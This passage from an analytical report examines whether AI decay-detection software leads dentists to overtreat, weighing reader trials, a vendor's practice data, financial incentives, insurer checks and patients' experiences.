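The same clinician may give the software too little weight when its confidence is high and too much when its confidence is low. Telling dentists to trust the software more, or less, would then fix one mistake and worsen the other. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine their own judgment with the AI's predictions properly, most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Their experiment covered only diagnosis, whereas the dentist who reads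 an X-ray normally also examines the patient and does the drilling, so handing a case entirely to the software is harder to imagine in dentistry.

Training might help, but an hour of it with AI made little difference in one trial. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, randomly assigned dental students in Saudi Arabia to practice for an hour on ordinary bitewings or on bitewings shown with and without the marks from Pearl's Second Opinion. The next day, 79 students took a test without software. Those trained with it averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the others averaged 27.4. The students therefore had not learned from the marks or come to depend on them, but one hour is too short to show the effects of years of daily use.

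### Trials designed to measure treatment

The trials so far have mostly studied accuracy, with treatment decisions as a side result. A Dutch trial, Radboud University Medical Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, has treatment decisions as its main outcome. According to its registry entry, it compares dentists' choices of no treatment, non-invasive treatment or a filling with a reference standard. The software marks decay but gives no advice about treatment.

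The researchers plan to recruit 25 dentists with at least three years of experience. Half will first read a set of bitewing X-rays with the software, and half without it. A month later, they will swap and read the same X-rays again. For lesions a dentist finds both times, the researchers can check whether the dentist chose a more invasive treatment when the software had marked them. In the Berlin trial, each dentist saw an image only once, so it wasn't possible to separate the effect of noticing more decay from that of treating the same decay more aggressively.

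The design counts both sealing a lesion and applying fluoride as non-invasive treatment, so it won't show a switch from one to the other. It includes about as many dentists as the Berlin trial, so it may not detect modest changes, and it also uses X-rays without patients.

Results are unlikely soon. Radboud University Medical Center planned to run its trial from October 2025 to June 2026, but registries still list it as not yet recruiting, and no results appear to have been published. Another trial, planned for June 2026 to May 2027 with 60 participants, will compare how the software affects the treatment decisions of early and experienced learners, according to Syfrah, a website that summarises trial records.

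## Treatment rates in dental practices that adopted AI

Reader trials record what dentists would do about an X-ray, but only practice records can show whether dentists fill more teeth once they use the software every day. The largest published analysis of such records comes from VideaHealth, a company that sells the software. Its white paper, *Dental AI*, compares treatment at 100 American practices before and after they adopted the company's product. Dentists planned more treatment afterwards and completed more of it.

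### What VideaHealth reported

The practices belonged to 41 dental chains, companies that own or manage many practices. VideaHealth analysed the records of 470,831 patients over nine months and made year-on-year comparisons. It focused on billing codes for restorative work (mainly fillings and crowns) and gum treatment. It waited three months after the last patient's visit before counting, so that patients had time to return for planned work.

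| Per practice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 4,269 | 4,269 | none |
| Share having restorative work | 21.3% | 21.6% | +0.3 points |
| Restorative income per treated patient | $546 | $605 | +11% |
| Restorative income a year | $497,281 | $558,279 | +12% |
| Share having gum treatment | 10.0% | 10.4% | +0.4 points |
| Gum-treatment income per treated patient | $210 | $241 | +15% |
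| Gum-treatment income a year | $89,579 | $106,849 | +19% |

"Income" here means net production, which is usually the value of the work after discounts. The two kinds of treatment together brought in $78,268 (13%) more per practice.

VideaHealth also counted the treatments themselves:

| Treatment | Planned | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| All restorative work | +22% | +13% |
| Crowns | +25% | +13% |
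| Fillings | +21% | +14% |
| Deep cleaning for gum disease | +22% | +22% |

### More work on about the same number of patients

The number of patients is identical in both periods, so VideaHealth seems to have fixed it and multiplied the other figures by it. The yearly totals are then estimates for a practice of that size, not sums from practices' accounts. VideaHealth also credits the software with "net new" patients, but this is the increase in how many of the same 4,269 patients had a given type of treatment. VideaHealth counted 14 more restorative patients a year in each practice.

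Fourteen extra patients at $546 each would bring in about $7,600, an eighth of the $60,998 rise in restorative income. The rest came from higher income per treated patient. For gum treatment, 18 extra patients accounted for a little over a fifth of the growth in income.

Judging by VideaHealth's figures, income per patient seems to have risen because patients had more treatment, rather than costlier treatment. Completed restorative treatments rose by 13% and restorative income by 12%, so the average treatment brought in about as much as before. The number of people having restorative work rose by less than 2%, so each of them had about 11% more treatments on average.

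Decay tends to cluster, which may explain the pattern. Suppose a patient has a deep cavity in one molar and a faint shadow on the tooth beside it. Without the software, the dentist fills the molar and overlooks the shadow. With it, the dentist notices and fills both, and the practice still counts one restorative patient. The second filling was probably unnecessary if the shadow was an enamel lesion, but if it was decay well into the dentin, the dentist would otherwise have missed a cavity. The second filling adds the same amount to the practice's income in either case.

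The rise is about as large as better detection would produce. In the Berlin trial, dentists found about an eighth more lesions with software. If dentists in the American practices gained as much and kept treating the same share of what they found, completed work would rise by roughly 13%. The match may well be a coincidence, since the software and patients were different and dentists in a clinic also look in the mouth. Nor is it reassuring, because the Berlin gain came from enamel lesions.

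Patients did not complete all of the additional treatment plans. Restorative plans rose by 22% and completed treatments by 13%, so if patients completed the usual plans at the usual rate, they completed the extra ones only about 60% as often, and about half as often for crowns. Some patients may not have returned within the three months, while others may have been put off by the cost or seen no reason to treat a tooth that didn't hurt. These unfinished plans probably prevented some overtreatment, but they're a poor safeguard because patients who needed a crown and couldn't afford it also went without.

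### Why were there more crowns?

Supporters of dental AI say it leads to smaller treatments. In Dental Products Report's *VideaHealth's Comprehensive Study Highlights Many Benefits of Dental AI*, Michael Scialabba, chief clinical officer of the chain 42 North Dental, says earlier detection allows "less expensive minimally invasive care". Crowns are hard to reconcile with that claim. A crown covers the whole tooth, and the dentist has to grind away much of the outer surface to fit it, so dentists mostly use crowns on teeth with extensive decay, cracks or large old fillings.

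One possible explanation is a backlog of untreated cavities. A large neglected cavity needs a crown soon after it is found, while early detection prevents crowns years later. Software could therefore raise the number of crowns in its first year and lower it afterwards. A sponsored interview, Group Dentistry Now's *DSO Shares How AI Increases Restorative, Perio Treatment*, describes how this might happen at Platinum Dental Services, a chain of 26 practices that uses Overjet's software. The software searches X-rays from the previous 18 months for untreated findings, and one patient wrote in a review that it had found cavities under existing fillings. Dentists often crown a tooth when a large filling fails.

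If VideaHealth's practices had a similar backlog, much of the growth would happen only once. Suppose a practice does 1,000 restorative treatments a year and has overlooked 130 cavities that already need treatment. If its dentists find and treat all 130 in the first year, the total rises by 13%, but there is no backlog left in the second year. Nine months of data aren't enough to tell a one-time rise from a lasting one, although VideaHealth presents the $78,268 as "annual growth".

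A less favourable explanation is that dentists became more willing to crown teeth they would previously have filled or left alone. Completed crowns and fillings rose at almost the same rate, which doesn't suggest a large shift of that kind. But the similar rise also counts against Scialabba's account, which implies a shift towards smaller treatments. VideaHealth gives no figures for fluoride or sealants, the treatments that should grow most if dentists are catching decay early and managing it without drilling.

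### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

VideaHealth attributes the growth to its software, but the evidence for this is weak because its study had no comparison group of practices without the software.

A year-on-year comparison removes the effect of the seasons. VideaHealth says the comparison also controls for changes in fees, but it can't do so by itself, because the later year includes any fee increase made in between. The later year also includes a year's worth of new dentists, equipment and managers. Some changes may have come with the software, for instance if a chain trained its staff in treatment planning at the same time. The large number of patients makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't correct for any of these changes.

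VideaHealth reports that all other kinds of treatment grew too, and takes this as evidence that dentists had not just moved their effort from one kind of work to another. It could equally mean the practices were growing for reasons unrelated to the software. If treatments the software doesn't affect had grown by 8%, for example, it would be reasonable to credit the software with about 5 points of the 13% rise. VideaHealth says that restorative and gum treatment grew faster than the rest, but not by how much. It also reports that combined income from these two rose by 27% in one quarter, April to June, about twice the main estimate, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the months chosen.

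It is also unclear how VideaHealth chose the practices. It says it picked them "semi-randomly", with an asterisk that leads to no explanation. The sample has two or three practices per chain and may leave out those that tried the software and gave it up. VideaHealth calls its data highly significant but reports no statistical test. It also doesn't report how much results varied between practices, so a few that grew very quickly could account for much of the average.

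VideaHealth sells its software on the promise of growth, so it has a reason to report a large increase. Critics of overtreatment also have reason to be careful with the 13% figure, because if it is inflated, practices did less extra drilling than it implies. The figures are closer to the results of the Berlin trial, in which dentists drilled more with software, than to those of the root-tip trial by Pul and colleagues, in which they were slightly more cautious. But none of the figures measures patients' health. VideaHealth did not report how deep the decay was, whether patients had less pain, or whether the treated teeth lasted longer.

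A chain could estimate the software's effect much more reliably, at little extra cost, by choosing at random which practices get it first. Large chains seldom install new software everywhere on the same day anyway. If 50 practices used it while 50 waited, fee rises and general growth would affect both groups, so the difference between them would be a fair estimate of the software's effect.

### The missing independent evidence

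No independent study appears to have measured whether practices fill or crown more teeth after adopting detection software. Researchers could look for a change in insurance claims, which record each treatment along with the tooth and the date. Many practices could serve as comparisons, since only 22.8% of dentists responding to a mid-2026 American Dental Association (ADA) survey used AI for imaging and diagnostics. Claims don't usually show whether the dentist used software or how deep the decay was, so researchers would also need adoption dates from the vendors or the practices, and X-rays for at least a sample of patients.

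Apple Tree Dental, a non-profit with nine clinics in Minnesota, would be a particularly useful place to study. More than 85% of its patients have public insurance, which pays less than their care costs, so if fillings rose after it adopted Overjet's software, profit would be an unlikely reason. Its database covers more than 206,000 patients and 5.8 million procedures. But the research it has published so far is about what staff and patients think of the software.

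Slashcheva, Schroeder and colleagues surveyed Apple Tree's clinical staff just after training and again about four months into using the software (*Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care*, 2025). Of 192 staff, 70 answered the first survey and 53 the second. Roughly half of the first respondents expected the software to make the detection of decay and gum disease more accurate. In the second survey, only about a quarter thought it did, and among dentists the share fell from 47% to 28%. The surveys were anonymous, so different people may have answered each time, and some respondents had hardly used the software by the second survey.

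At four months, fewer staff thought the software made patients more willing to accept treatment than had expected this at the start. But the four percentages reported for dentists, hygienists, therapists and assistants are the same as those for accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.

Patients were more enthusiastic. All 25 who completed a survey found the coloured marks at least slightly helpful, and 92% planned to follow the recommended treatment. But the dental provider who had just shown them the marks guided them through the survey in the treatment room, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. There was also no comparison group that saw plain X-rays, so it is unclear how many patients would have agreed without the marks. Slashcheva and colleagues had the impression that the marks were especially good for explaining early decay and how to stop it without drilling.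 If that holds up, the marks could persuade some patients to accept fluoride, as well as persuading others to have fillings. The researchers say more research is needed on whether the software changes what dentists recommend.

For a second study, Apple Tree and CareQuest Institute, an American oral-health organisation, interviewed 11 providers at five of the clinics. The providers said they felt more confident in their diagnoses and found the software useful for spotting early disease, but thought it couldn't replace their own judgement. Their confidence is hard to interpret, because dentists in the Amsterdam study felt surer with software even when they were wrong.

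Dentaltown's *JADA Pilot Study Tests Two FDA-Cleared AI Tools* (2026) describes a study at the Veterans Affairs health service in Los Angeles, in which Owais Farooqi and colleagues checked two AI products against the records of 90 patients. Each patient had a full set of X-rays and six to twelve months of follow-up, and trained examiners decided which findings were real. The products had specificities for decay of about 80% and 84%, so they marked decay in roughly one of every five or six cases where the examiners found none. Areas they left unmarked were sound 97% of the time, though that is easier to achieve where decay is uncommon. The researchers recommend that clinicians confirm every positive finding. The study measured only accuracy, but the same method of comparing marks with later records could show which marks led to a filling.

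### Telling overdue treatment from overtreatment

A rise in fillings is good news if dentists had been missing cavities and bad news if they are now drilling lesions that would have stayed harmless. The most direct clue is how deep the decay was when the dentist treated it. In this invented example, a practice goes from 100 fillings to 113 after adopting software, and the extra 13 could fall in very different places:

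| Depth of decay | Fillings before | After, if dentists were missing cavities | After, if dentists treat milder decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enamel only | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Outer dentin | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| Inner dentin | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 113 | 113 |

Dental chains already have the X-rays needed to fill in such a table. Someone who can't see the software's marks would have to grade the decay on those X-rays. The middle row would still be open to dispute because dentists disagree about outer-dentin decay, so it would help to know whether the tooth surface had broken.

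Another approach is to follow lesions that the software marks and nobody treats. A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) could allow this. Overjet's software analyses patients' X-rays without influencing their care, and researchers compare its findings with diagnoses that dental students made and faculty approved. About one patient in nine, chosen at random, returns for another examination within two years. Most lesions that only the software found should still be untreated by then, so the researchers could check how many have got worse.

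The two-year wait may be too short. By the Berlin group's formula, only about 10% of inner-enamel lesions in low-risk 20-year-olds would reach the dentin in that time. Patients in the study also get new X-rays only if their usual care calls for them, and decay between the teeth is hard to see without an X-ray.

Researchers could also follow patients at VideaHealth's practices who never had the filling or crown their dentist planned. If most of those teeth needed larger repairs within a few years, the dentists were right to plan treatment, but if most stayed the same, the plans were too aggressive. The follow-up would be imperfect, because patients whose teeth start to hurt are more likely to come back than those whose teeth are fine, and some patients will have gone to another dentist.

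Researchers could also count treatments over a longer period, using the same logic as studies of overdiagnosis in breast screening. A dentist who fills a cavity two years early adds one filling to this year's total and removes one from a later year's. If the software only leads dentists to find decay earlier that was going to need treatment anyway, the number of fillings should rise for a while and then fall back, compared with similar practices without the software. Root canals and extractions should also fall. If fillings stay higher year after year, and root canals and extractions don't fall, dentists are probably treating lesions that would never have caused trouble. Some of those fillings will fail and need replacing, although it would take a long time, or a great many teeth, for this to show.

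A blinded review would be a quicker check. Independent dentists would look at X-rays from before and after adoption, in mixed order and without the AI's marks, and decide by agreed rules which teeth needed a filling. They would have to include untreated teeth, because reviewing only treated teeth can reveal needless fillings but not neglected cavities.

Suppose that before adoption, 10 of the 100 fillings were needless and dentists overlooked 20 cavities, and that afterwards, 17 of the 113 fillings were needless and dentists overlooked 14. The software would then have led to six more necessary fillings and seven more needless ones. Its value would depend on how much worse it is to leave a cavity untreated than to drill a tooth that didn't need it.

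## Whose interests are served when the diagnosing party is paid for treatment

A dentist who recommends a filling usually also places it and earns money from it, so when detection software flags additional faint findings on a dental X-ray, the dentist deciding what to do about them has a financial reason to treat. A radiologist in a public screening programme, by contrast, generally earns nothing extra when a woman goes on to have surgery.

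### A service the buyer cannot judge

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't tell whether they needed it, even after buying it. If a dentist fills a painless tooth and it still doesn't hurt a year later, the patient can't tell whether it needed filling, and drilling has removed the evidence. Undertreatment is easier to discover, because a deep cavity the dentist overlooked will probably hurt eventually.

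Doctors, like lawyers, taxi drivers, car mechanics and financial advisers, know more than their customers (Balafoutas, 2020), and some of these experts take advantage of it. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) describes field experiments in which Greek taxi drivers took longer routes more often with passengers who knew less, and with passengers who said an employer would repay the fare.

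In theory, competition can keep experts honest if they can charge only for the treatment they provide. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which reports experiments on markets where AI systems give the expert advice, starts from a standard model with invented amounts. The model predicts that experts and their customers will earn 24 units in total under this rule, compared with 12 if nothing restrains the experts. Under the rule, competing experts end up with the same profit on every treatment, so they have no reason to favour one. But Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve equal profits in practice. Dentists, for example, usually earn more from a filling than from advice about brushing.

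The New Republic, introducing a podcast on needless dental work, says that high costs and shrinking insurance payments may give American dentists an incentive to "creatively diagnose", as one dentist put it. It says nobody knows how common this is, because there is little reliable research or oversight. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) lists money as one of many influences on doctors, along with their beliefs, training, experience, colleagues and lack of time.

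### Adding a payment to the threshold

The basic formula for the treatment threshold, H / (B + H), counts only benefit and harm to the patient. To include payment, let m be the extra profit the dentist makes by treating instead of waiting, measured on the same scale as B and H. Its size depends on the fee and on how much weight the dentist gives to money. The dentist treats when

p × B − (1 − p) × H + m > 0, which rearranges to p > (H − m) / (B + H).

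If B and H are both 1, the threshold without payment is 50%. A margin of 0.3 lowers it to 0.7 / 2, or 35%. This can happen even with an honest dentist, who may settle doubtful cases in favor of the treatment they are paid for without noticing.

The same margin has very different effects depending on what is at stake for the patient. In this table the harm to a healthy patient, H, is always 1:

| Net benefit to a sick patient, B | Threshold without payment | Threshold with a margin of 0.3 | Fall in percentage points |
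|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 7% | 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 56% | 24 |
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 30 |

Payment hardly changes the decision when treatment is very valuable, but changes it a great deal when the disease is mild. In the last row, treatment does a sick patient no good, yet a dentist who is 80% sure of the diagnosis will go ahead. A more accurate diagnosis doesn't protect this patient, because greater certainty only takes the dentist further past the threshold. A dentist who is completely certain will treat whenever B + m is above zero, so a margin of 0.3 is enough to make a filling worthwhile for the dentist even if it leaves the patient slightly worse off, as drilling an enamel lesion can.

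Software matters most where payment has already lowered the threshold for treatment, because many of its extra findings are borderline. Suppose it points out 400 shadows that a dentist would have missed, with chances of being decay spread evenly between 20% and 60%, and that B and H are again both 1. A dentist with a threshold of 50% fills 100 of them, of which 55 are decayed and 45 are sound, so patients gain 10 units overall. A dentist with a threshold of 35% fills 250, of which about 119 are decayed and 131 are sound, so patients lose about 12 units. Both dentists would fill a cavity they were 95% sure of, with or without the software.

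### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk and colleagues measured unnecessary dental treatment directly, before detection software was in common use. In 2016 they sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists, drawn at random from the 865 in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had an enamel lesion between two teeth. Under Swiss guidelines, such a lesion should not be filled, and four dentists advising the researchers examined him and independently agreed. At each visit the man handed over the same X-ray, said a dental hygiene practice had taken it, and asked for a check-up. If the dentist proposed treatment, he asked for a cost estimate.

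Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, about $550 at the time. An X-ray taken after the study showed that the lesion had not advanced.

Dentists with time to spare were more likely to recommend needless fillings. Those who did so could offer an appointment in 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, and each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of a needless recommendation. Neither the number of dentists nearby nor a practice's price level made a significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues explain the link with spare time by noting that a dentist with a full diary has to give up other work to place a needless filling, while a dentist with a free hour gains from any filling that covers its costs. In the formula, spare time raises m even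 if the fee stays the same.

The researchers could not assign waiting times at random, so other explanations are possible. Patients may avoid dentists they think are poor, and those dentists may also give worse advice. Some of the needless recommendations may have been honest mistakes. The man had one main lesion, two fainter ones and a harmless shadow under an old filling, yet across the 50 cost estimates the dentists proposed to fill at least 13 different teeth. A dentist who only wanted to sell a filling could have picked the main lesion. Detection software might have corrected some of these misreadings, but it would probably also have marked the main lesion, giving a dentist inclined to fill it a coloured mark to point to.

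Swiss law requires dentists to display their price level, but only 39% of those studied did. The dentists who displayed it were about 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. The researchers suggest that people who follow one rule tend to follow others. Practice owners, who keep the profit, were about 16 points more likely than employed dentists to recommend a filling, but that result was only weakly significant.

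The researchers also changed how the patient presented himself. When he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student, 17 of 45 dentists recommended a filling. When he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, 9 of 45 did. On another 90 visits, he mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions, and 27% of the dentists recommended a filling whichever outfit he wore. Overall, the prospect of a second opinion made no significant difference. Most Swiss adults pay for their own dental care, so the patient would have had to pay for any filling himself.

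### AI advice under three kinds of pay

Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tested whether AI can offset a financial incentive to overtreat. They recruited 120 medical students in Wuhan and gave each 20 short cases from China's medical licensing examination. Each case offered five medicines, one of them correct. Students could choose one or two, and they knew a second medicine was never necessary. To represent the patient's health, the researchers donated to a children's cancer charity, giving 8 yuan for the correct medicine alone, 6 for the correct one plus a wrong one, 2 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two wrong ones.

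A third of the students earned 3 yuan per case regardless of what they chose. Another third earned 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 for choosing two, much as a dentist earns more for doing more fillings. The rest earned the most for choosing only the correct medicine, and less if they added another. Every student answered each case unaided, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4 and answered again. The model's advice was right about 74% of the time.

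| How the students earned money | Chose two medicines, alone | Chose two medicines, with AI | Included the correct one, alone | Included the correct one, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay for every case | 24.3% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| More pay for two medicines | 58.1% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 82.5% |
| Less pay for an extra medicine | 26.0% | 9.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

AI advice reduced overtreatment under all three payment schemes and made students more accurate. Wang and colleagues estimate that money accounted for 57% of the overtreatment among students who earned more for prescribing two medicines. The remaining 43% also occurred where students had nothing to gain from it. Much of it was probably hedging by students unsure of the answer, which advice can reduce by supplying the knowledge they lack.

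AI did much less to reduce the effect of pay. With AI, students who earned more for two medicines still chose two 42.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% among students on fixed pay without AI. AI narrowed the gap between those two pay schemes only from 34 percentage points to 27. Even so, patients benefited more, as measured by the average donation, with AI and the worst pay scheme (6.09 yuan) than without AI and the best one (5.45 yuan).

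The study probably overstates how much the AI helped, because every student answered each case a second time with the advice in view, and some might have improved just by thinking again. The AI also named one medicine, in effect advising against a second, whereas dental software that marks decay shows dentists more things they could treat. A closer dental equivalent would be software that recommended fluoride for a shallow lesion.

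Wang and colleagues published a later version in the Journal of Health Economics in 2025, with 196 practising physicians as the main participants. According to a summary, *AI Support Reduces Unnecessary Treatment and Improves Accuracy*, AI lowered the rate of unnecessary treatment by between 10.9 and 25.7 percentage points, depending on the pay scheme. The drop was largest for physicians on fixed pay, whereas for the students it had been largest under the scheme that penalised extra medicines. In both groups, AI helped less when participants earned more by treating more. A registered field experiment, *How Incentives affect physicians' AI-assisted Decision Making*, is designed to study how AI information and a financial incentive tied to in-person visits affect physicians in an online health-care market.

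### What vendors promise

Dental software companies sell to practices, so their advertising describes what a practice gains. Pearl's *AI for the Whole Practice* says that its software helps clinicians identify 37% more disease, that patients accept treatment 30% more often, and that practices make twice as many diagnoses of gum disease. It also says that practices produce $30,000 more a month, but elsewhere gives the average as $15,000 without explaining the difference. Even the lower figure comes to $180,000 a year, more than twice the gain VideaHealth reported for its customers. Pearl also sells scheduling and insurance tools, so the increase may not come only from extra fillings.

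Pearl's claims are hard to believe together. If dentists found 37% more disease, recommended treatment at the usual rate, and persuaded 30% more of their patients to accept it, the amount of treatment would rise by 78% (1.37 × 1.30 = 1.78). VideaHealth reported a rise of only 13% in completed restorative work. Pearl doesn't say how it measured its figures, and they are better evidence of what dentists want to buy than of what the software does.

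Pearl also advertises help with what it calls "hidden dentistry". Its system can load up to 18 months of old X-rays, and a morning report for staff lists priority cases and treatment that patients have not yet scheduled. Some of these patients will have neglected cavities that need attention. Others will have shallow lesions that a dentist chose to watch, and a reminder to schedule treatment would work against that sound decision.

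Vendors do have a reason not to mark too much, because dentists who see obvious mistakes stop trusting the product. In Dentaltown's *AI in Dental Radiographs*, a summary of an online discussion among dentists, several users reported frequent false alarms in which the software mistook overlapping teeth, some white fillings and a normal dark band near the neck of the tooth for decay. But the risk of losing dentists' trust only discourages marks that they can easily recognise as wrong. A correct mark on a harmless lesion does the vendor no harm, and it may earn the practice a fee.

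### What chain managers can see

A dentist working alone who decides not to treat a faint shadow on an X-ray often leaves no record that anyone could check. Software records the shadow, and in a dental chain the manager can read that record. The manager can then compare the number of findings with the number of treatments sold, even without the training to judge whether a particular tooth needed a filling.

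Suppose the software marks 100 surfaces in a month, of which 35 are sound, 40 have decay only in the enamel, and 25 have deeper decay that needs a filling. A careful dentist fills the 25, offers fluoride for the 40, and leaves the 35 sound surfaces alone. The manager's report then shows 75 marks without a filling. A colleague who fills 60 of the same 100 looks far more productive, although at least 35 of those fillings were needless. The manager could also use the report to look for dentists who fill too much.

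The evidence that managers use the software this way is anecdotal. In the Dentaltown discussion, several dentists employed by chains said office managers used AI output to question their diagnoses or push for more treatment. Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, heard similar accounts from dental office staff, who didn't want to be named because they feared for their jobs. She told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that their bosses could now see the AI's readings and would ask why the dentist hadn't drilled a tooth or sold a gum treatment (transcript published as StationLM's *Can the U.S. Rein in Prediction Markets?*, 2026). These accounts agree, but we can't tell from them how common the practice is, and people with a complaint are more likely to speak up.

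A fixed salary would normally put m near zero, but pressure of this kind can give a dentist a reason to drill if they expect a difficult meeting after leaving a mark untreated.

More dentists now work in businesses where this could happen. The share of American dental practices owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, nearly doubled between 2015 and 2021, according to Butkovic's *How does private equity ownership really affect dental practices?* (2026). Most of those purchases involved dental chains. Chains also adopt software for many dentists at once. GenSmile, a British group, is introducing Pearl's software at all 38 of its practices, according to Zenopa's *GenSmile Rolls Out Pearl AI Across 38 UK Practices* (2026), though the announcement doesn't mention pressure to treat.

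### Joanna Stern's gums

Stern's reporting began with her own visit to a dentist, which she describes in her 2026 book *I Am Not a Robot*. The dentist turned on Pearl's software, which showed a lot of plaque on her teeth, and recommended four sessions of deep cleaning, a treatment for gum disease that involves scraping the roots below the gum line. Stern had never needed it before. She expected to pay thousands of dollars and wasn't sure her insurance would cover it. Other dentists told her that her gums were not that bad and that better cleaning at home should be enough. She never had the treatment, and concluded that practices "are using AI to try to upsell you on dental procedures".

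Landymore reported in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* that all the other dentists had disagreed with the AI's analysis. Tanz, Pearl's chief executive, disputed this two weeks after the podcast, saying that the software had found real plaque and the dentists differed only over how to treat it. Stern's account partly supports both. She recalled other dentists saying that they didn't see the problem, but also that they could see what the AI was showing and thought it wasn't serious. She also said that staff took measurements and told her these looked bad too, which Landymore leaves out. Dentists normally judge gum disease by measuring the gap between tooth and gum as well as by X-ray, so the recommendation may not have rested on the software alone.

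If Tanz is right, Stern's case was not a false positive, but the deep cleaning could still have been overtreatment, and a correct finding makes overtreatment easier to sell. Tanz also asks why patients pay extra for AI to check their mammograms but are suspicious when a dentist offers something similar. Stern answered on the podcast that she has a high risk of breast cancer and wants to know about every small abnormality, while a little plaque doesn't matter much to her. The payment-adjusted threshold is consistent with her answer, because a profit margin hardly changes the right decision when early treatment may save a life but can change it a great deal when the benefit is small. The person who gives a woman her mammogram results is also less likely than a dentist to be the one who would perform the treatment.

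Tanz's central defence is that Pearl's software doesn't diagnose and that only the dentist does. Pearl's director of clinical AI made the same argument in July. Schuhmacher (2026), in *Dentistry's Trust Problem*, concedes that the charge of upselling "may sometimes be true", but says that any tool can be misused and that good practice is the dentist's responsibility. That is right as a matter of professional duty. Schuhmacher gives a fair example of why a person needs to make the decision. She might only watch a small area of decay in a patient who comes every six months and cleans well, but respond more urgently to the same X-ray in someone with extensive decay who hasn't been seen for years.

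But finding and deciding are less separate than Pearl suggests. Pearl advertises how many additional diagnoses and how much additional income follow from its findings. ADA's *The Future of Dental Practice Management* describes other software that does more than mark findings. The software identifies teeth whose bone loss exceeds the criteria for treating gum disease, and labels decay with treatment options. The dentist can show the patient the labelled image during the appointment. The dentist can still reject the suggested treatment, but then has to do so in front of a patient who has just read it.

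The marked image persuades patients partly because it seems impartial. Patients know that a dentist profits from a filling and may discount the advice, but the computer doesn't bill them. Stern said that the red box around a deep cavity "scares the crap out of you". In the Dentaltown discussion, dentists reported that patients trusted a diagnosis more when they saw it marked, and accepted treatment more often. Schuhmacher has seen many patients go from confusion to confidence once she showed them what she saw. This helps people who need treatment and might otherwise refuse it. It also removes a safeguard for people who don't need treatment, because doubt might have led them to decline a needless filling.

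The AI is also not fully impartial, because the vendor, and sometimes the dentist, chooses its alert setting. Neither is obliged to tell the patient which setting was chosen. In one of the arrangements in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human experts choose the objective their AI pursues, and that objective is visible. A dental patient looking at a coloured mark has no equivalent information about the alert setting.

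Stern's experience is a single case and doesn't show that the software caused the recommendation. More than a quarter of the Zurich dentists recommended needless fillings without AI. Researchers could test whether such software makes this worse by repeating the experiment with practices that use it and practices that don't.

### Insurers with the opposite interest

An insurer loses profit on every filling it pays for, so it gains by refusing doubtful claims. If it weighs the patient's interests correctly but also counts a cost of 0.3, its threshold is (H + 0.3) / (B + H), or 65% when B and H are both 1. The patient's own threshold is 50%, and the dentist's, with a margin of 0.3, was 35%. When a shadow has between a 35% and 65% chance of being decay, the dentist would recommend a filling and the insurer would refuse to pay for it, even if they agreed on how likely decay was.

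Insurers can use the same kind of software as dentists to check the X-rays submitted with claims. In the Dentaltown discussion, dentists feared that insurers would use products such as Overjet's to deny claims whenever the software's findings differed from the dentist's. They also asked who sets the thresholds and what happens when two systems give different results. Nothing requires the dentist's system and the insurer's to use the same alert setting, so one could mark a lesion where the other did not.

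A check by the insurer can protect patients from unnecessary drilling. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an experiment in which computer repairers charged significantly more when the customer had insurance, which suggests that someone needs to check the bills. But an X-ray that the AI leaves unmarked is weak evidence that a tooth is sound. In the Amsterdam study of early decay, dentalXrai Pro on its own marked only 55% of the decayed surfaces. An insurer that refused every claim without a mark would have turned down nearly half the claims for real lesions. That would do little harm if the lesions needed only fluoride, but some of them had reached the dentin.

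An insurer's refusal to pay doesn't necessarily prevent treatment, either. A patient who trusts the dentist may pay for the filling in full, and then the insurer has saved money without protecting the patient. American dental plans also usually limit their annual payments. Once a patient reaches the limit, the insurer has no further reason to examine the dentist's recommendations.

Vendors have begun to sell dentists software for these disputes. Trust AI (2026) announced in September that it had connected VELMENI, a dental AI product with FDA clearance, to a practice-management system, under the headline "Trust AI Just Made Your X-Ray Fight the Insurance Company". A dentist can use a marked X-ray to defend a legitimate claim that an insurer would otherwise reject. The risk is that marks become valuable as evidence for payment, regardless of what they show about the patient's health. If dentists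 need marks to get paid, they have a reason to prefer software that marks more findings, while insurers have a reason to prefer software that marks fewer.

Schuhmacher argues that insurance coverage reflects the insurer's incentives, not the patient's clinical need. The warning is reasonable, but a dentist's recommendation can reflect incentives too. When the insurer and dentist disagree, the patient can't tell from their decisions who is right about the tooth.

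### When the diagnosis itself brings in money

In some parts of health care, an organisation earns more when it records a diagnosis, whether or not treatment follows. The largest example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American public insurance programme for older people. The government pays insurers a monthly amount for each member and raises it for members with certain recorded conditions. This adjustment has a sound purpose, because without it insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But it also lets insurers earn more by finding additional diagnoses in members they already have.

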